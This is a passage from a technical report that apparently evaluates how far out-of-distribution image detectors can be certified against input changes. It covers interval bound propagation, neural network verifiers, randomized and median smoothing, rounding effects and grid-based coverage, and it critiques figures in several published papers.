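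A very high guaranteed AUC also bounds the miss rate. If the false alarm rate is f, every missed outlier looks less outlying than at least a share f of the ordinary images. The miss rate is therefore at most (1 − AUC)/f, and with the guaranteed AUC this holds for altered outliers too. At 5% false alarms, the bound is below 100% only if the guaranteed AUC is above 95%. None of ProoD's results in the table come close to that, but GOOD100 reaches 98.1% on SVHN. Its miss rate is at most 1.9%/5%, or 38%, so it provably flags the whole ball around at least 62% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Meinke and colleagues didn't test detectors trained on SVHN, so their conclusion may hold only for harder in-distribution data.

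### From single balls to a source of outliers

Each certificate covers only one ball. The guaranteed AUC is an average over the outliers chosen for the test, so, like an ordinary AUC, it does not measure performance on outliers that nobody collected. For example, GOOD80, trained on SVHN, had a guaranteed AUC of 91.3% with CIFAR-10 images as outliers but 3.9% with smoothed random noise, although its AUC on the unaltered noise was 96.8%.

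The balls cover very little of the space between the sampled outliers. In an image with 256 levels per value, a radius of 0.01 allows each value to move up or down by at most two levels. A ball around a 32 by 32 colour image therefore contains at most 5^3072 images (about 10^2147), and 10,000 certified balls would cover at most 10^2151 of the 10^7398 possible images. More importantly for a buyer, a second selfie taken a moment later would normally lie outside the ball around the first, because a slight movement changes many pixels by much more than 0.01.

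Meinke and colleagues considered taking the worst case over all the outliers as well as over each ball. They rejected this because a single outlier with high confidence would bring the AUC close to zero. A detection rate over all possible sources has the same problem.

A supplier can instead combine the proofs with random sampling. Suppose a tester draws 59 outliers independently from a source Q, and IBP proves that the detector flags the whole ball around each one. By the zero-miss formula, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the same is true for at least 95% of Q's outliers. If so, an attacker who receives a random outlier from Q and stays within the radius will succeed at most 5% of the time. The claim requires no assumption about the attacker's skill, but it still depends on Q and the radius. It also covers only altered outliers, so an attacker could still alter ordinary images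 to cause false alarms.

### Progress since ProoD

As of October 2026, no published method seems to have clearly improved on ProoD's guarantees for balls of this kind, though a less prominent result may exist. The most direct successor is DISTRO, which places a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of ProoD's classifier (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023, *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*).

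With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, DISTRO's average adversarial AUC over several outlier datasets was 83.2%, compared with 64.2% for ProoD. Some of this gain may reflect weaker attacks, because the denoiser adds randomness that disrupts gradients. The guaranteed AUC stayed at about 59.5%. It could hardly have risen, since the proof already assumes the worst about the classifier and uses only the discriminator, which DISTRO keeps. (A separate guarantee in the same paper, based on random smoothing, covers a different kind of ball, and Franco and colleagues warn against comparing the two.)

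One of their tables also contains an impossible result. For a retrained version of ATOM, a detector trained against attacks, it lists a guaranteed AUC of 97.6% and an adversarial AUC of 62.8%. A guaranteed AUC can't be higher than the AUC measured under an attack on the same images, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. A buyer can check any certificate this way.

*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) avoids IBP by using a network whose scores for two inputs can't differ by more than the straight-line distance between them. If an outlier scores 0.80, no change of length 0.05 can bring its score below 0.75, however many layers the network has. When an attacker may alter both outliers and ordinary inputs by up to ε, the gap between their scores shrinks by at most 2ε, so a tester can calculate the guaranteed AUC from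 the unaltered scores alone. However, GOOD and ProoD allow every pixel value to change by up to 0.01, and covering all such changes would require an ε of about 0.55 for 32 by 32 colour images.

Larger changes remain difficult. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) argues that at the common radius of 8/255, about three times the radius in ProoD's main tests, certified methods can't compete with training against attacks. ProoD's guaranteed AUC on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 outliers falls from 46.1% to 39.2% at that radius. More recent work on robust detectors often relies on evidence from attacks, which doesn't provide guarantees. Stoica and colleagues, for instance, used attacks to measure gains of up to 40 AUC points over earlier detectors.

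Other recent papers with "certified" or "certification" in their titles prove different claims. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) guarantees that a detector rejects every adversarial example within a stated straight-line distance, though the detector also raises some false alarms. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the classifier give a wrong answer, so the guarantee doesn't cover an unaltered selfie sent to a food classifier. Balachandran's certificate limits false alarms and wrong additions to the detector's store. In one stress test, an attacker moved each outlier three-quarters of the way towards the nearest ordinary input in feature space. The certificate held, but the detection rate fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

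## Verifying detectors with solvers and random smoothing

Most suppliers' detectors lack the special training that GOOD and ProoD rely on, so interval bound propagation (IBP) would usually prove nothing about them. A supplier can instead run a solver that looks for a proof case by case, but this works only for fairly small networks. A supplier can also add random noise to each input and certify the detector's typical response. This works for networks of any size, but the certificate covers a modified detector and only small changes to the input.

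### What a verifier does

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a property. For a detector, the set could be the perturbation ball around a selfie, and the property could be that the detector raises an alarm for every image in the ball. The verifier may return a proof or a counterexample, which here is an image in the ball that raises no alarm. It may also give no answer, often because it ran out of time.

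*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it proves every true property. IBP is sound but incomplete. In the earlier example of ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), its upper limit on a ball was 0.4, while the true maximum was 0.2.

A better incomplete method bounds each ReLU from above with a straight line. In that ball, z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so ReLU(z) is at most (z + 0.2)/2 and ReLU(−z) is at most (−z + 0.2)/2. Adding the two limits cancels z and gives 0.2, the true maximum. In larger networks, this method also leaves a gap between the bound and the true maximum.

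A complete method closes the gaps by splitting into cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second ReLU is zero and the first equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.2. The other case is symmetric. Each case involves only linear formulas, which a solver can handle exactly. But a network with 50 ReLUs that could each be on or off has up to 2^50 cases, or about 10^15, so modern verifiers split only where a fast incomplete method fails.

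No known method avoids this growth for every network. Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so it belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general method. Counting all the violations is even harder. Given unlimited time, a complete verifier would always finish, but in practice it often reaches a time limit without an answer.

### Turning a detector's score into a property

Verifiers are usually built for networks of weighted sums and ReLUs, and for properties written as linear inequalities on the network's outputs. Most detector scores don't have this form.

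For softmax confidence, a supplier can use the verifier to bound the differences between logits, as GOOD's bounds do. Small differences guarantee low confidence, but they aren't necessary for it. For example, nine logits of 0 and one of −5 give a confidence of 11%, although the largest difference is 5.

A similar approach works for the energy score. If m is the largest logit and there are K categories, the energy lies between −m − log K and −m. A proof that no logit exceeds m therefore gives a lower limit on the energy, and this limit is too low by at most log K, or about 2.3 for ten categories.

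Distance scores are harder to encode. The Mahalanobis distance multiplies features by one another, and the detector raises an alarm only if the input is far from every category. Verifying a detector that compares an input with its nearest training example requires a proof for every stored example, or 50,000 proofs for CIFAR-10. Density models add exponentials and often a second network. ODIN alters the input using the network's gradient, so a verifier would have to encode the gradient as well.

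### The size of network that verifiers can handle

Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe a current verifier that tracks sets of the form

c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m, with Pα ≤ q.

Here c is a central input, each v is a direction of change, and the inequalities limit how far the input may move in each direction. Applying weighted sums to such a set gives exactly another set of the same form. At a ReLU, the exact method may have to split the set, while the approximate method encloses the result in a slightly larger set.

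They tested it on two safety properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and on OVAL21, a benchmark of small image classifiers. The time limit was 15 minutes per case:

| Test | Method | Proofs | Counterexamples | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 3 (20 cases) | Exact | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| ACAS Xu, property 3 (20 cases) | Approximate | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| ACAS Xu, property 4 (20 cases) | Exact | 9 | 3 | 8 |
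| ACAS Xu, property 4 (20 cases) | Approximate | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| OVAL21 (30 cases) | Approximate | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The approximate method found more proofs than the exact one on property 3 because the exact one kept running out of time. On both ACAS Xu properties, the approximate method took less than a second per case on average.

Other verifiers do better on image classifiers. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) ran five top-scoring verifiers on benchmarks from VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, with six minutes per case. The best result on each benchmark was 20 of 30 cases solved for OVAL21 and 47 of 90 for simple networks for handwritten digits.

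Troxell and colleagues say that verifiers can now handle networks with millions of weights, but the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. A large network may be easy to verify if few of its ReLUs can switch within the ball. Still, these results give little reason to expect proofs for a detector built on ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights and takes much larger images. Neither set of tests included an OOD detector. NNV3 can't yet handle attention layers, which many newer image models use. However, two of the five verifiers in Troxell and colleagues' tests solved all 35 of the small attention cases.

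NNV3 has a sampling mode for networks that are too large for its other methods. Tumlin and colleagues used it on TinyYOLO, an object-detection network, and got an answer for each of three properties in about two minutes. The result means that, with 99.9% confidence, at least 99.9% of inputs drawn at random from the ball have outputs within a computed set that satisfies the property. Each property took 9,230 random inputs, exactly as many as a plain test needs to show a 99.9% rate at that confidence when one failure is allowed. The guarantee does not cover an attacker, who would look for inputs in the remaining 0.1%.

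### Proving a limit on average confidence

Some detectors are random by design. A dropout network randomly switches off some units on each run and averages the results of several runs. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) verifies properties of such averages. For an outlier, the property is that the average softmax confidence in every category stays below a limit. It must hold for every noise distribution in a stated class, because the exact noise a sensor will add is usually unknown. An ordinary perturbation ball is the special case in which each distribution produces only one fixed change.

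Let x₁, …, x_K be the outputs of the network's layers, and let c(x_K) be the confidence. For any functions λ₁, …, λ_K,

c(x_K) = [c(x_K) − λ_K(x_K)] + [λ_K(x_K) − λ_{K−1}(x_{K−1})] + … + λ₁(x₁),

because everything cancels except c(x_K). The average confidence is therefore at most the sum of the largest average that each term can have on its own. This replaces one problem about the whole network with a separate, easier problem for each layer.

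Suppose the network has a single random output a between 0 and 1, and the confidence is 0.1 + 0.9a². The noise can produce any a in this range, but the average of a is at most 0.1. The worst single value, a = 1, gives a confidence of 100%. Let λ(a) = 0.9a. Subtracting λ(a) from the confidence leaves 0.1 + 0.9(a² − a), which is never more than 0.1. The average of λ(a) is at most 0.09, so the average confidence is at most 0.1 + 0.09, or 19%.

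Every choice of λ gives a valid limit, and Berrada and colleagues prove that the best choice gives the exact answer. Finding the best λ is as hard as the original problem, so they use simple families of functions and improve them step by step. Only the final evaluation has to be rigorous. (One of their worked examples prints a limit of about 0.37 on a quantity whose true value is 0.61. It uses the average of a bell curve from before the curve was cut off at 0 and 1. The slip doesn't affect the theorem.)

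They tested the method on a dropout network not specially trained for verification, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as outliers. The guaranteed AUC rose from 0% with earlier methods to 29%, and from 5% to 23% for a class of noise distributions. These are improvements for an ordinary network, but both results are below the 50% AUC that a constant score would get.

A limit on average confidence still allows high confidence on some runs. If the average is 19%, confidence could reach 80% on almost a quarter of runs. The detector must therefore use the average rather than the confidence from a single run.

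### Rotations and lighting

A slightly rotated selfie normally lies outside the perturbation ball. In *Verification on Out-of-Distribution Detectors Under Natural Perturbations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) verify detectors over ranges of natural changes like this one, using a method called Vood. They argue that standard verifiers can't be applied to detectors because detectors have an unusual structure. That is fair for many scores but too strong for softmax confidence, which Berrada and colleagues verified.

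Vood needs only the detector's score for each image, not its internals. It relies on a proof that most detector scores are Lipschitz continuous under these changes, meaning that the score can't change by more than some constant L times the size of the change to the image. Suppose a selfie may be rotated by up to 10 degrees either way and the score changes by at most 0.02 per degree. A tester computes the score at 11 angles, two degrees apart, and the lowest is 0.55. Every other angle is within one degree of a tested one, so the score never falls below 0.53. With a threshold of 0.50, the detector raises an alarm at every angle.

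A plain grid grows quickly with the number of factors, and eleven settings for each of five factors require 161,051 scores. Vood uses a space-filling method to turn a search over several factors into a search along one winding curve. Such a search can concentrate on stretches where the score might still be below the threshold. Zhang and colleagues report that Vood was more accurate and efficient than the methods they compared it with.

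The weak point is L, because the proof shows only that such a constant exists, and Vood estimates its value from sampled slopes, using extreme value theory (the statistics of maximums) and a safety factor. If the true limit in the example were 0.06 per degree, the guaranteed score would be only 0.49, and the detector might miss some angles. Sampling could miss a steep drop over a very narrow range of angles. Vood's guarantee therefore depends on the estimate of L, and a certificate should state that value as an assumption. Even so, a range of rotations and lighting is much closer to what users produce than a ball of changes too small to see.

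### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces a detector with a majority vote. The new detector makes many copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, and runs the original detector on the copies. It raises an alarm if the original detector does so for more than half of them.

If a share p of all possible noisy copies raise an alarm, and p is above one half, the vote provably stays the same for every change to the input of straight-line length less than

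R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The worst case is a detector that raises alarms on one side of a flat boundary. If a share p of the copies fall on the alarm side, the boundary is exactly σΦ⁻¹(p) away, and the vote changes only when the input crosses it. Any other shape of alarm region with the same p is at least as safe.

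The tester can't run every possible noisy copy, so they use a sample to bound p, the probability that a noisy copy raises an alarm. Suppose σ is 0.12 and 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies of a selfie raise an alarm. With 99.9% confidence, p is at least 98.6%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.986) is about 2.20, the radius is 0.12 × 2.20, or about 0.26.

This confidence level has a firmer basis than one for a sample of outliers, because a computer drew the noise samples from a known distribution and the tester doesn't have to assume anything about where outliers come from. A claim about a source Q still requires outliers drawn at random from Q, as with IBP. If the supplier certifies 59 of these outliers, each at 99.9% confidence, the chance of a false claim is at most about 5% from the sample of outliers plus 5.9% from the noise.

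The certified changes are small. A change of length 0.26 spread evenly over a 32 by 32 colour image moves each value by less than 0.005. With σ = 0.12, 10,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 0.38, even if the detector raises an alarm on all of them. Covering the balls in ProoD's main tests on such images requires 0.55. Doubling the radius of 0.38 would take about 90 billion copies. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p but hides more of the image.

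The certificate also applies only to the smoothed detector, so it does not cover the product if a supplier sells the faster original detector instead.

### Certifying a median score

Many detectors need a smoothed score as well as a smoothed alarm, for instance to compute an AUC. Averaging the noisy scores works poorly if the score is unbounded, because a few extreme values can dominate the average. The median avoids this problem, and the vote's guarantee also bounds the median.

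For any score t, if a share Φ(r/σ) of the noisy copies score at least t, then at least half still do after any change of length r, so the median is still at least t. The median therefore can't fall below the Φ(−r/σ) quantile of the original noisy scores. By symmetry, it can't rise above their Φ(r/σ) quantile.

For σ = 0.1 and a radius r of 0.1, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. The tester sorts the scores of 10,000 noisy copies of the selfie and takes the 1,470th lowest, which is slightly below the 16th percentile to allow for sampling error at 99.9% confidence. If that score is 0.53, the median stays above a threshold of 0.50 for every change of length up to 0.1. Similarly, the 84th percentile gives an upper limit on the median for an ordinary image, where an attacker might try to cause a false alarm.

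Stoica and colleagues build their detector, ROSS, on median smoothing but don't prove any limit for it. ROSS computes the median of 25 noisy scores with σ = 0.1 and measures how much the scores vary. If the median is on the ordinary side of a cutoff, ROSS adjusts the input's score to look even more ordinary, especially when the noisy scores vary little. The cutoff lets 95% of held-out ordinary images pass.

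This bonus never moves an input across the cutoff. If the supplier uses the cutoff as the alarm threshold, ROSS raises the same alarms as the plain median, and the percentile limit applies to both. The results mostly fit this. At a 5% false alarm rate, the average miss rates of ROSS and the plain median differ by less than half a percentage point on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, ROSS's average miss rate is eight points lower, possibly because the threshold in the test differed from the cutoff.

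The evidence for ROSS comes from attacks. On CIFAR-10, an attack that changed each pixel value of the outliers by up to 8/255 cut the AUC of softmax confidence to 3.8%, while ROSS kept it at 52.7%. The main attacks targeted the original score. Stoica and colleagues also tried one aimed at ROSS, with five noisy copies and a radius of 4/255, and found it weaker. A better attack could still lower ROSS's AUC.

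Median smoothing could hardly certify changes of this size. A change of 2/255 in every value has a length of 0.43, more than four times σ, so the limit would be a score that only about seven in a million noisy copies fall below. Estimating it would take about a million copies per image. At 8/255, no feasible number of copies would be enough. Adding more noise can worsen detection on unaltered images. In one version of ROSS, raising σ from 0.025 to 0.25 raised the AUC under the strongest attack from 19% to 50% but lowered it on unaltered images from 91% to 59%.

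### DISTRO's certified results

Noise is a particular problem for detectors because a noisy photograph of a pizza may itself look like an outlier. DISTRO's denoiser reduces this problem, and it runs for only one step so that it doesn't add new content. It clearly helps with ordinary images. With σ at 0.12, Franco and colleagues certified the correct category for 82.8% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 33.9% for ProoD, although they counted an image as certified at any radius above zero.

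They also report what they call a guaranteed AUC, based on smoothing, but the way they calculate it doesn't support the name. Over several outlier datasets, it averages 89.0% for DISTRO, 52.4% for ProoD and 48.9% for an ordinary classifier.

Their theorem limits how fast the smoothed confidence can rise. If the highest smoothed confidence p is above one half, then the confidence anywhere within a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) is at most

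√(2/π) Φ⁻¹(p) + p.

For p = 60%, the limit is 80%. When p is above about 66%, the limit exceeds 100%, so the formula is informative only for a narrow range of outliers, all of which the classifier already treats as fairly ordinary.

The theorem doesn't apply to images with a confidence below one half, which should include most outliers. Franco and colleagues give these images a score of 0, the most outlying score possible, so an outlier without a certificate counts as if it had a perfect one. For example, a change of length 0.05 could raise an outlier's smoothed confidence from 45% to as much as 61%, but the calculation uses 0%. They also raise the scores of certified ordinary images to their upper limits, which makes those images easier to separate from the outliers.

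The same noisy copies are enough for a sound calculation. For a fixed radius r, the smoothed confidence can rise from p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ), whether or not p is above one half. The tester would use this limit for every outlier and leave the ordinary images unchanged. The 89.0% shouldn't appear in a certificate until someone does this calculation for DISTRO.

### When the deployed arithmetic differs

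Verifiers usually model networks as calculating with exact real numbers. A deployed network rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, evaluating 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right can give 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor may change the order in which it adds the same numbers between runs.

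Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for the ideal network and still be wrong about the deployed one. Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but that protects only the proof about the ideal network. Szász and colleagues tested verifiers on networks built to be sensitive to rounding details, and all the verifiers could certify a property that the deployed network lacked.

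For an honestly built detector, the differences are normally tiny, and a safety margin can cover them. If rounding can change the score by at most 0.001, the supplier should prove a score of at least 0.501 for an alarm threshold of 0.50. The 0.001 bound must hold for every order in which the hardware might do the calculations. A buyer who doesn't trust the supplier has more reason to worry, since someone could build a network to exploit the differences. The buyer should at least require a description of the hardware and software that the certificate covers.

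NNV3 can verify part of the gap directly by treating each stored weight as a range, which covers the rounding that happens when a developer compresses a network. When Tumlin and colleagues allowed for 8-bit rounding in one layer of a digit classifier, NNV3 proved that 69 of 100 test images kept their category. NNV3 doesn't yet model low-precision arithmetic during the network's calculations. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit, as a possible way to get sound proofs about deployed networks.

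Randomized smoothing avoids much of the problem if the tester runs the noisy copies on the deployed system, because the alarm count then includes the effects of that system's arithmetic. However, the theorem assumes exact Gaussian noise, and the computer rounds the noise it generates.

### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers are complicated programs, and they are hard to test because nobody knows the right answer for most benchmark cases. According to Troxell and colleagues, VNN-COMP settles some disagreements by majority vote and treats a case as proved if no verifier finds a valid counterexample.

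They therefore built 225 cases in which the network was designed to give the same answer throughout the ball. In one design, the first layers map the whole ball to a single point, so the rest of the network, however large, must give a constant output. In another, ReLUs come in pairs, and at least one ReLU in each pair is always on. A verifier that treats each ReLU separately has trouble proving this, and one of the five verifiers solved only 2 of the 14 cases with this design.

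Several verifiers wrongly reported counterexamples, mostly because of numerical tolerances. For example, some failed when the radius was 99.9% of the largest radius at which the property holds. Some known answers are less certain than others. For 31 cases, the largest radius came from an optimisation program, which also makes rounding errors. For another 22, the team searched numerically for violations and kept the cases where it found none.

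A separate test, with cases where the property was false, exposed a more serious fault. One popular verifier claimed to have proved false properties because it mishandled conditions joined by "or", a bug its developers have since fixed. Detectors often need such conditions. For example, a Mahalanobis detector does not flag an input if it is close to the first category, or the second, or any other.

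Running the detector on a false counterexample exposes the error, but a false proof is harder to notice because it gives the buyer no input to test. The buyer can ask for the result to be reproduced with a second verifier that uses different code, and can attack the detector inside the certified set. A single successful attack would show that the proof is wrong or doesn't apply to the deployed detector.

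## Designing experiments that search or cover instead of sampling

A tester who draws 59 random outliers wants to estimate a detector's miss rate, which requires a random sample from a stated source. A buyer who attacks a certified detector to check the proof wants to find a miss and can choose inputs in any way that helps, because a miss is real however someone found it. An experiment can also aim to cover all of a defined space, such as every rotation of a selfie by up to 45 degrees.

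Suppose a detector misses one in a million of the images that a program can render. A random sample of 10,000 images has a 1% chance of including a miss, while a good search might find hundreds of misses in the same number of runs. Finding hundreds this way wouldn't show that the miss rate is high. Misses can also exist when a random sample contains none, so the tester has to cover the whole space of images to rule them out.

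### Searching among plausible outliers

Most attacks on detectors stay inside a small perturbation ball. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, searched larger spaces of images that a person would still recognise as outliers. Whereas OD-test moves to a new outlier dataset, they vary the outliers within one dataset. A short list of numbers z describes each outlier, and a generator g turns z into an image. They used three generators:

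- The affine generator rotates a collected outlier by up to 45 degrees either way, and also shifts, scales and shears it. This takes five numbers.
- The colour generator changes a collected outlier's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.
- The GAN generator is an image-generating network trained on the outlier dataset. It makes new images from 64 numbers.

The search looks for the z whose image gets the lowest score, meaning the outlier that looks most ordinary to the detector. A method that only ever moves to lower scores can get stuck, so Yoon and colleagues use a random walk called the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm:

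1. Start at a random z.
2. Make a small random change to z and compute the new score.
3. If the score is lower, accept the change. If it is higher by Δ, accept the change with probability exp(−Δ).
4. After 2,000 steps, keep the lowest-scoring outlier visited.

The walk occasionally moves to a higher score, which lets it leave one low point and reach another. (The paper's appendix prints the acceptance rule with the opposite sign, apparently by mistake.) The experiments used 5,000 walks, or 10 million steps, for each detector and generator. The search needs only the detector's score, so a buyer could run it without seeing the network.

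They tested 14 detectors with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, and used house numbers (SVHN) and celebrity faces as outliers. Six of the detectors had an AUC above 99% on unaltered house numbers, so an ordinary test could hardly tell them apart. The search could:

| Detector | Unaltered house numbers | Affine | Colour | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.3% | 74.7% | 48.4% | 16.9% |
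| SNGP (a network designed to preserve distances) | 99.4% | 76.1% | 89.2% | 48.8% |
| ATOM (trained against attacks) | 99.6% | 90.8% | 97.4% | 61.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 99.7% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% |
| ROWL (trained against attacks) | 99.7% | 67.5% | 96.9% | 65.9% |
| CSI (learns from altered copies of ordinary images) | 99.8% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% |

CSI did best, probably because its training already includes similar changes of shape and colour. But its AUC on faces fell from 89.0% to 48.4% with the GAN. GOOD's AUC fell from 94.3% to 56.5% when the search could rotate and stretch house numbers, changes that its proofs for perturbation balls don't cover.

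The figures in the GAN column depend on how long the search ran. All 5,000 walks explore the same space, so with unlimited time each would find the same worst outlier. Yoon and colleagues therefore also report where the worst outlier ranks among 10,000 ordinary test images. CSI scored the worst generated house number as more outlying than about 6,900 of them, so flagging it would mean false alarms on about 31% of ordinary images. SNGP scored its worst generated house number as more ordinary than all 10,000.

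A miss can also show a developer what is wrong with a detector. The Mahalanobis detector accepted images with a pink or cyan tint, and the SSD detector repeatedly accepted faces of blond white women. Outlier exposure and CSI each caught the worst outliers found for the other, which is a reason to combine detectors of different designs. But the experiment did not include a search for outliers that fool both at once.

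Some of the worst GAN images looked like noise. Yoon and colleagues kept them because noise is also out-of-distribution, so a low number in the GAN column doesn't always mean that a plausible picture fooled the detector.

### Robustness claims that failed under stronger tests

A detector can also pass an attack because the attack targeted something other than the detector. OSAD, a defence that adds denoising layers to a classifier, was originally tested with attacks on the classifier's answers. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* compared these with attacks on the detector itself, using CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. OSAD's detection AUC was 81.3% under attacks on the classifier and 54.4% under attacks on the detector.

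The same paper attacked earlier detectors, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8/255. When the attack altered both ordinary images and outliers, the best of them had an AUC of 41.5% on CIFAR-10, which is worse than guessing. Some stayed above 50% when the attack altered only the outliers. The paper's own detector, ATD, kept an AUC of 69.3% when the attack altered both. That figure also comes from an attack, so a better attack could lower it.

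Meinke and colleagues retested ATOM and ACET, using networks that ATOM's developers had published with claims of near-perfect robustness at a radius of 8/255. The retest used a radius of only 0.01, about a third of that. With house numbers as outliers, the AUCs were:

| Network | In-distribution data | Unaltered outliers | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | CIFAR-10 | 99.6% | 8.6% |
| ATOM | CIFAR-100 | 93.6% | 0.2% |
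| ACET | CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 87.6% |
| ACET | CIFAR-100 | 90.2% | 0.0% |

The ACET network for CIFAR-10 held up on the other outlier sets too, so training against attacks can work, but it is unreliable. When Meinke and colleagues retrained ACET for CIFAR-10 with a different network design and different training outliers, its AUC on altered house numbers was 4.6%. A retrained ATOM for CIFAR-100 kept an AUC of 67.0%, but it classified only 68% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 77% for a normally trained network.

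The same pattern appeared in May 2026, when the attack by Stoica and colleagues that broke softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 also reduced the AUCs of the energy score and two others to below 6%. The direction of the attack matters too. PRO, a detector that alters each input to lower its confidence before scoring it, had an AUC of 56.0% when the attack made ordinary images look like outliers, but only 10.5% when it made outliers look ordinary. A tester who tried only the first attack would have greatly overestimated PRO's robustness. ROSS had similar AUCs against both attacks.

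*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals from an existing classifier: its energy score, how close its answer is to changing, and how much the answer varies when the image is flipped or cropped. In a comparison with 15 other detectors on ordinary images that an attack had altered to fool the classifier, TriScore had the best average AUC on each of four ImageNet networks. But the attacks targeted only the classifier, as in OSAD's original tests, so the result doesn't show how TriScore performs against an attacker who also tries to avoid detection. Gursoy and Mansard acknowledge this and don't claim a certificate. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the robustness of detectors as insufficiently explored, which still seems fair.

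### Why an unsuccessful search proves nothing by itself

Two of these papers attacked ATOM by searching the same kind of ball and got very different results. Both used CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, house numbers as outliers and a radius of 0.01. ATOM's AUC was 99.2% after the search by Yoon and colleagues and 8.6% after the attack by Meinke and colleagues. Both teams measured 99.6% on unaltered house numbers, so they probably tested the same published network, though on different samples of outliers. Yoon and colleagues used only the detector's score and said that their search should be weaker than one with access to the network.

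However many inputs a search tests without finding a failure, it can't show that none exists without a further assumption. Suppose a search tests a million images in a ball and the detector flags every one. A second detector could give the same scores on those images and accept everything else in the ball. The search would go the same way on both detectors, so its result can't distinguish them. To conclude that the rest of the ball is safe, the tester has to know something about how the score behaves between the tested images.

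Yoon and colleagues point out that their random walk would find the lowest score given enough steps. But nobody can say how many steps are enough for a particular detector. They also acknowledge that a detector with a perfect result in their test could still miss some outliers.

An unsuccessful search is better evidence if the tester knows how good the search is at finding misses. The tester can check this by altering a copy of the detector so that it accepts a small, known group of outliers, then seeing whether the search finds them. Finding them shows only that the search can find misses like the planted ones.

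A proof can also bound how much a search might have missed. In ProoD's main tests, the adversarial AUC was almost equal to the guaranteed AUC, so a better attack could hardly have lowered it. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and uniform noise as the outliers, ProoD's AUC under attack was 94.7%, but its guaranteed AUC was only 35.0%. The true worst case could be anywhere in between, and Meinke and colleagues suspect that a stronger attack would lower the 94.7%.

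### Covering a space with a grid

The argument behind Vood, which covered a range of rotations with 11 scores, works for any number of factors. Let s(z) be the detector's score for the image with setting z, and suppose the scores at any two settings differ by at most L times the distance between the settings. The tester places a grid over the space of settings. Let h be the largest distance from any setting to its nearest grid point, and let t be the alarm threshold.

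If a grid point scores at least t + Lh, every setting assigned to it scores at least (t + Lh) − Lh = t, so the detector flags it. If all the grid points score that high, the detector flags every setting in the space.

For example, suppose the tester wants to cover one selfie at every rotation from −45 to 45 degrees and every brightness from 0.5 to 1.5 times the original. These are the ranges that Yoon and colleagues searched. The tester divides each range into 100 steps and tests the middle of every combination, which takes 10,000 tests. No setting is then more than 0.45 degrees and 0.005 units of brightness from a tested one. If the score changes by at most 0.02 per degree and 0.02 per hundredth of brightness, the most it can drop between tests is

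0.45 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.019.

With a threshold of 0.50, the test certifies the whole space if all 10,000 grid points score at least 0.519. Scoring them takes ten seconds at 1,000 images per second. A score below 0.50 is a miss. If a score falls between 0.50 and 0.519, the tester can use a finer grid around that point.

With six factors at 100 steps each, the grid has 10^12 points and takes about 32 years to evaluate. The necessary margin also grows, because the score can drop along each factor. If it can drop by 0.01 along each, every grid point must score at least 0.56.

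A coarser grid is possible only if the scores are well above the threshold. Ten steps per factor would need a million tests, but scores would have to exceed the threshold by 0.6, which is impossible because they can't exceed 1. If the detector scored at least 0.90 everywhere on the grid, 15 steps per factor would be enough, requiring about 11 million tests, or three hours.

Grids are impractical for the GAN generator's 64 numbers, because testing even two values of each would require 2^64 tests, or about 2 × 10^19. The outlier space where the search was most damaging is therefore also the hardest to cover.

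The certificate for rotation and brightness covers only one selfie. As with perturbation balls, certifying 59 randomly drawn selfies extends the claim to at least 95% of selfies from the same source, with 95% confidence. This takes 590,000 tests, or about ten minutes.

### Where the limit L comes from

The grid proof depends entirely on L. For rotation, L is the limit on how far the image can move per degree, multiplied by the limit on how much the score can change per unit of movement. A tester can calculate the second limit from the network's weights by multiplying the limits for each layer, but the result is often too large to be useful. For example, if each of ten layers can at most double distances, the calculated limit is 1,024.

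Suppose that rotating an image by one degree moves it a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5. If the network's score can change by at most 1,024 per unit of distance, L is 512 per degree. Covering 90 degrees then takes 57,600 tests for rotation alone, even if every tested score is 0.40 above the threshold. If the score can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, L is 0.5 per degree and 57 tests are enough.

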